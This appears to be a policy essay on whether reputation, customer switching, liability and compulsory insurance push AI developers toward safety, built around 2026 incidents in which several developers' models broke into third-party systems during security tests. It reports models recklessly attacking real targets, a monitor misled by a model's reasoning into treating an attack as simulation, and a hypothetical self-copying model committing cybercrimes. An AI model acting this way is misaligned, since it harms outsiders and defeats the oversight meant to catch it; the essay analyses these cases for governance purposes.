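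None of this happened while a customer was using the product. Anthropic's models were running without the safeguards it builds into its released products, and the company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The organisations whose systems the models entered were third parties. Karpoff's account predicts that firms lose little business by harming third parties, so the developers should have kept most of their customers. But a business that gives an AI agent access to its own computers might reasonably take what happened to others as a warning, as a robotaxi passenger might after the car fails to notice a pedestrian.

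Customers also had to decide whom to blame. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin (*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026) that the Google incidents involved the same security issues as those at other developers, and that Irregular had since fixed all the known issues on its side. In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thought its models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. Customers who made up their minds in July had therefore relied on a milder account.

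### What customers did

Share prices are little help in judging whether reputation disciplines AI developers. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares or published its finances at the time, so analysts relied on spending data. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, do have listed shares, but both earn most of their revenue from advertising.

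The most useful figures come from Ramp, an expense-management company that tracks what share of its American business customers pay each AI developer. Anthropic was gaining customers long before the incidents. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* put Anthropic's share at 14.3% in October 2025, compared with 35.8% for OpenAI. By April 2026 Anthropic led 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic in August, the first full month after the disclosure, up 0.34 percentage points from July.

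Anthropic therefore gained more customers than it lost that month. Its growth was much slower than in April, when its share rose 3.8 points, so the incidents may have put off some potential customers. Growth may also have slowed because Anthropic already sold to over two-fifths of the market and had fewer customers left to win. The spring and summer levels may not be comparable either. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) gives May figures for both companies far above April's, which suggests that Ramp changed how it calculates or presents the shares.

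The index would also not show a partial loss of trust. The Decoder notes that it records which developers a business pays, but not how much the business spends or how heavily it uses their products. A bank that moved its sensitive work from Claude to a rival but kept one Claude subscription would still count as Anthropic's customer. Many businesses could do this easily. Kharazian reported in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026, twice the share a year earlier.

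Spending stalled just after the disclosures. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report, puts growth at 1.5% across August and September, down from 42% in July. The summary attributes the stall to price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that customers' use of the models kept rising. If customers buy twice as much at half the price, spending stays flat even if none of them leave, so the stall need not reflect lost trust. Kharazian's *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (2026) also points to cheaper models. Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that spending had reached a new peak by October, 1.65% above September's.

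There is no sign of a general retreat from AI. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September, after a steady rise since late 2022. But adoption grew more slowly in August, according to Ramp, and nobody knows how fast it would have grown without the incidents.

The incidents became public so close together that it is almost impossible to separate trust in a firm from trust in the technology. If OpenAI's model had been the only one to break into another company, researchers could have checked whether businesses moved to Anthropic or stopped buying AI. But Anthropic disclosed its own incidents about a week later, and Meta confirmed another within days of that. By the end of July, a customer who had at first blamed only OpenAI had reason to blame Anthropic too. Market shares could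 stay the same either because customers distrusted all the developers equally or because they didn't care about the incidents. People also generalise more readily from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms than from one person's failure to other people, so several failures in a row may have looked like a problem with AI itself.

Some observers expected a commercial penalty. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead told Osmonbekov that trust in the most advanced models "has been eroded", and that security now mattered more when businesses chose a supplier. He may well know what technology buyers are saying, but he gave no figures, and buyers can ask more about security without changing what they buy.

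### What a buyer can see

Customers notice ordinary faults in AI products quickly. A chatbot that invents facts or writes code that doesn't run annoys its users, and reviewers and public benchmarks compare how often each product does so. Trout, whose article on insurance covers both everyday faults and catastrophes, expects competition to produce a good deal of safety work on these everyday faults, because a developer that solved them would win customers from its rivals. AI customers are in a much better position to judge what they are buying than airline passengers, who can't tell a well-maintained aircraft from a neglected one.

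Reputation may be less effective against rare and dangerous behaviour, because even the developer may not see it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations its models had entered knew about the breaches until the week Anthropic announced them. Anthropic found the three breaches by searching about 141,000 test records. That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company discovered in August while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Its checks before release had not shown that its models could behave this badly.

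Better monitoring may not fully solve the problem. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the old records, one type missed the most serious incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the exercise as a simulation, though other monitors would have caught it. A business choosing between AI suppliers has far less information than Anthropic had, so it can hardly reward the developer whose models are least likely to cause such an incident.

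Developers also decide much of what buyers hear. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google did not think its incidents required public disclosure. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google in its headline of keeping quiet "for months". The headline is a little harsh, because Irregular told the developers about the problem only in late July, about seven weeks before Google confirmed it. But by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed similar incidents, and Google confirmed its own only after the Wall Street Journal had the story. Meta was quicker, but Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, described its statement as brief and vague.

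Anthropic published far more, including a full record of its worst incident and an admission that it had misjudged the cause. There is no evidence yet that customers rewarded it for this or punished Google for waiting. Some observers wondered whether disclosure was a form of advertising. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta joked that Anthropic was boasting: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." Unlike faulty brakes in a car, a model's break-in at a company shows that the product is capable, so news of it might attract some customers who ought to be worried.

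Independent comparisons could give buyers better information. Trout gives the example of car insurers, which fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. A similar rating for AI would have to cover individual models, because models from the same developer can behave very differently. In one of Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer Anthropic models.

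A good score on a published test would not show how a model behaves in situations nobody thought to test. If developers competed on these tests, they might also train their models specifically to do well on them. Crash-test ratings have a similar weakness, but they still give carmakers a reason to build stronger cars.

### Easy to leave, but for whom?

Businesses that distrust an AI developer can often change supplier in days, whereas airlines that distrusted Boeing faced a ten-year queue at Airbus. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between models "minimal", and Begeek reports that businesses switch according to performance, price and limits on their data. Switching is presumably harder for companies that have built a model deeply into their own software.

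Customers who can switch easily can punish a developer for safety failures, but they can also leave for a rival that is better in any other way. In May 2026, just after Anthropic had taken the lead, VentureBeat (2026) described three threats to its position, none of them about safety: rising costs, a shortage of computing power and the way it charges for use. A developer that delays a model by two months for extra testing risks losing customers to a faster rival immediately, while the accident it is trying to prevent might never have happened anyway.

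Customers also had no obviously safer supplier to switch to. Anyone who wanted to avoid companies whose models had broken into real systems would have had to rule out OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. They could have chosen a smaller developer, but one with no known incidents may only have run fewer tests. A company that looks more thoroughly for bad behaviour will find more of it, so customers who simply count disclosed incidents will punish companies for testing thoroughly.

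### Harm to users

Some of the people harmed by AI products are their users. Trout mentions a growing number of cases in which a chatbot slowly reinforced a user's delusions. Families have also sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to a relative's suicide.

If the families are right, reputation should be a stronger check here than in the hacking cases, because the people harmed were using the product. But a user whose delusions a chatbot is reinforcing may be the least likely to see a problem with it. Many young users will also not be paying customers. Their parents may react strongly, while a business that buys OpenAI's coding tools may see no connection with its purchase. The Ramp figures cover only businesses, so they could not show a loss of trust among families.

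The suits may later have more effect on OpenAI's reputation if they reveal internal documents, as Shapira argues litigation can. The threat of damages would also give OpenAI a reason to protect young users even if no parent cancelled a subscription.

### Safety as a selling point

Reputation could lead a developer to invest in safety even if customers don't leave after an accident, because businesses may ask about safety before they buy, or the engineers it wants to hire may care about it. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected companies with a better reputation for safety to attract both talent and customers more easily. The argument about talent is plausible because a small number of researchers can choose between several well-paid offers. If it is right, employees would also act as a check on how a developer treats outsiders,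 because they may object to harm that customers ignore.

Delaney and colleagues also categorised 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The results suggest that commercial motives favour some kinds of safety over others.

| Research topic | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Making better use of human feedback in training | 39% |
| Understanding what happens inside a model | 24% |
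| Testing for dangerous abilities | 11% |
| Designing systems that are safe from the start | 3% |
| Building small examples of misbehaving models to study | 1% |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with each other | 0% |

Research on the most popular topic also makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little additional incentive to work on the last three topics, and thought these might progress slowly without outside funding. The count leaves out unpublished work and is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of what the companies are studying now. Still, the pattern fits the theory that a developer worried about its reputation starts with the faults customers can see.

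A decision to hold back a finished model would be stronger evidence than published research, because the developer would be giving up sales. Even then, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company feared losing customers, was concerned about regulators and lawsuits, or believed that the release would be wrong.

An agent that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so even a developer with no interest in public safety might delay it. A harder test would be whether a developer would delay a model that customers loved and that endangered only people who weren't customers.

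### Rare catastrophes

Trout's main argument, written in December 2025, is that markets deal reasonably well with frequent harm to customers but badly with rare, very large harm to outsiders. One of his examples of the latter is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The incidents disclosed in summer 2026 also happened during tests and harmed outsiders, but did far less damage.

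Competition makes the problem worse. The owners of a fast-growing AI company can lose everything if a rival overtakes them, and Trout thinks they fear this much more than an accident that will probably never happen. As evidence that developers neglect catastrophes, he points to reports of rushed safety tests and to OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on how to control future, more capable systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research prioritized more. Fewer of them said "much more" when the examples of such research included everyday problems such as bias, which modestly supports his view that researchers see catastrophes as the more neglected problem.

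Safety research also has benefits that a developer can't keep for itself. If one company spends heavily on a method for controlling AI agents and publishes it, its competitors can use the method for free. Each company may therefore wait for another to fund the research.

A further difficulty is that a developer cannot lose more than it is worth, however much harm it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer worth $100bn has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $500bn of harm. Halving that chance would save society an average of $250m a year but would save the developer at most $50m. The developer would therefore turn down a safety programme that halved the chance for $200m a year, even if every customer would leave after the catastrophe and every victim could sue.

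Trout is less worried about this than earlier writers on AI liability were, and less worried than he used to be. He asked whether developers could pay $20bn in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Several start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from their investors. His figures date from 2025, and both companies have grown quickly since. But $20bn is not an estimate of the harm an AI system could do. In a catastrophe on the scale of the invented example, even a very large company would leave most of the damages unpaid.

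### An AI Three Mile Island

Trout compares the shared reputation of AI developers with that of American nuclear operators at the time of Three Mile Island. If one developer caused a catastrophe, demand for AI could collapse or governments could impose severe restrictions, and careful developers would suffer too. Each developer therefore has a reason to free-ride on the others' caution.

If ten developers each judge independently whether a powerful model is safe to release, the most optimistic one effectively decides. Adding more developers raises the chance that one of them makes a catastrophic mistake, even if they all want to help humanity. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. The threat of lost business doesn't correct it, because the developer that releases the model doesn't expect an accident.

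A shared reputation can lead companies to hide failures as well as prevent them. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that they settled abruptly under pressure from other nuclear operators, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. AI developers that feared for their common reputation might similarly press a competitor to keep an incident quiet.

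It is uncertain how closely AI would follow the nuclear pattern. Businesses kept paying for AI after four developers reported break-ins, and Waymo kept growing after Cruise lost its permits. Neither case involved a catastrophe, and people may judge an industry differently after hundreds of deaths. On the other hand, many people use a particular AI system every day and would miss it, whereas electricity customers did not choose a reactor for its own qualities. AI users might resist restrictions like those on nuclear power, which few people opposed.

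Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, as the beginnings of a counterpart to the nuclear operators' inspection institute, but thinks it has "a very long way to go". The nuclear operators acted only after an accident frightened them, and AI developers compete with each other much more directly than nuclear operators do.

### Compulsory insurance

Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes. He has a professional interest in the idea because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of several start-ups selling insurance for AI. His article states that the company did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI supported.

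An insurer that sets each developer's premium according to its risk makes the developer pay every year for the possibility of a future disaster. The developer can lower its premium by being more careful. The insurer can also inspect its customers, refuse to cover the worst of them, require certain precautions as a condition of the policy and fund safety research. Its interest is in avoiding claims, whichever developer outcompetes the others.

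Companies can already buy some cover for smaller AI faults, and Trout sees little reason for governments to intervene there. Existing policies exclude much of what could go wrong in a catastrophe, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, and their limits are far too low. Trout therefore proposes requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes. Ideally, a few large developers would buy this cover from one specialised insurer, preferably a *mutual*, which its customers own. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned and controlled.

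Members of a mutual insurer would pay for each other's accidents, so each would want to know how careful the others were. The mutual would also fund research that benefits all of them, which would remove the temptation to wait for a competitor to pay for it. Trout also hopes that official approval would protect members from accusations of illegal collusion when they agree on safety practices.

Insurance is weaker as a purely financial incentive. In the invented example, an insurer providing $20bn of cover would expect to pay out $20m a year. Halving the risk would cut a fair premium by $10m, so the developer's total saving would rise only from $50m to $60m, far below the programme's $200m cost. The insurer would have no financial reason to insist on the programme either, though it might insist on cheaper precautions. This fits Trout's own claim that insurance would guarantee a minimum level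 of safety but not the ideal one.

There are other objections:

- Insurers have almost no data on AI catastrophes. Trout accepts that they struggle with risks nobody has foreseen, but doubts that any other institution does better. A single insurer would also mean a single estimate of the risk, and if that were too low, every developer would be underpaying.
- Insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect.
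- Insurers sometimes look for cheaper ways to avoid paying claims than preventing accidents. Critics whom Trout cites describe insurers that charged too little in order to win business, encouraged customers to tick boxes, or helped them hide information.
- Three Mile Island happened even though nuclear operators already had liability insurance. Trout answers that their insurer at the time was an ordinary company, and that the mutual they set up afterwards worked better. But the operators also created their inspection institute after the accident, and federal regulators became stricter, so the mutual's own contribution is hard to isolate.
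- Politicians might treat compulsory insurance as a substitute for direct regulation. Insurers would also become a lobby with an interest in keeping the rule, whether or not it prevented accidents.

Insurance also depends on liability, because a developer has little to insure against if courts will not hold it responsible. Liability is most useful where reputation has the least influence, since a stranger harmed by an AI system can sue without having been a customer. Trout cites evidence that stricter liability sometimes makes little difference to the safety of ordinary products, where customers already exert some pressure.

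Lawsuits also have limits in a catastrophe. Victims have to show who caused the harm, which may be very difficult if several companies' AI agents were interacting. A government may feel obliged to rescue a developer it considers vital to the economy, and a developer that expects a rescue has less reason to fear lawsuits. Compensation also comes only after the damage, and is impossible if the disaster leaves nobody able to pay.

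Some politicians want rules that apply earlier. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about Meta's incident that called for federal testing standards, containment of models during tests, and a duty to disclose failures. A disclosure rule would give customers more of the information they need to choose between developers. Containment rules would protect outsiders even if no customer cared about them.
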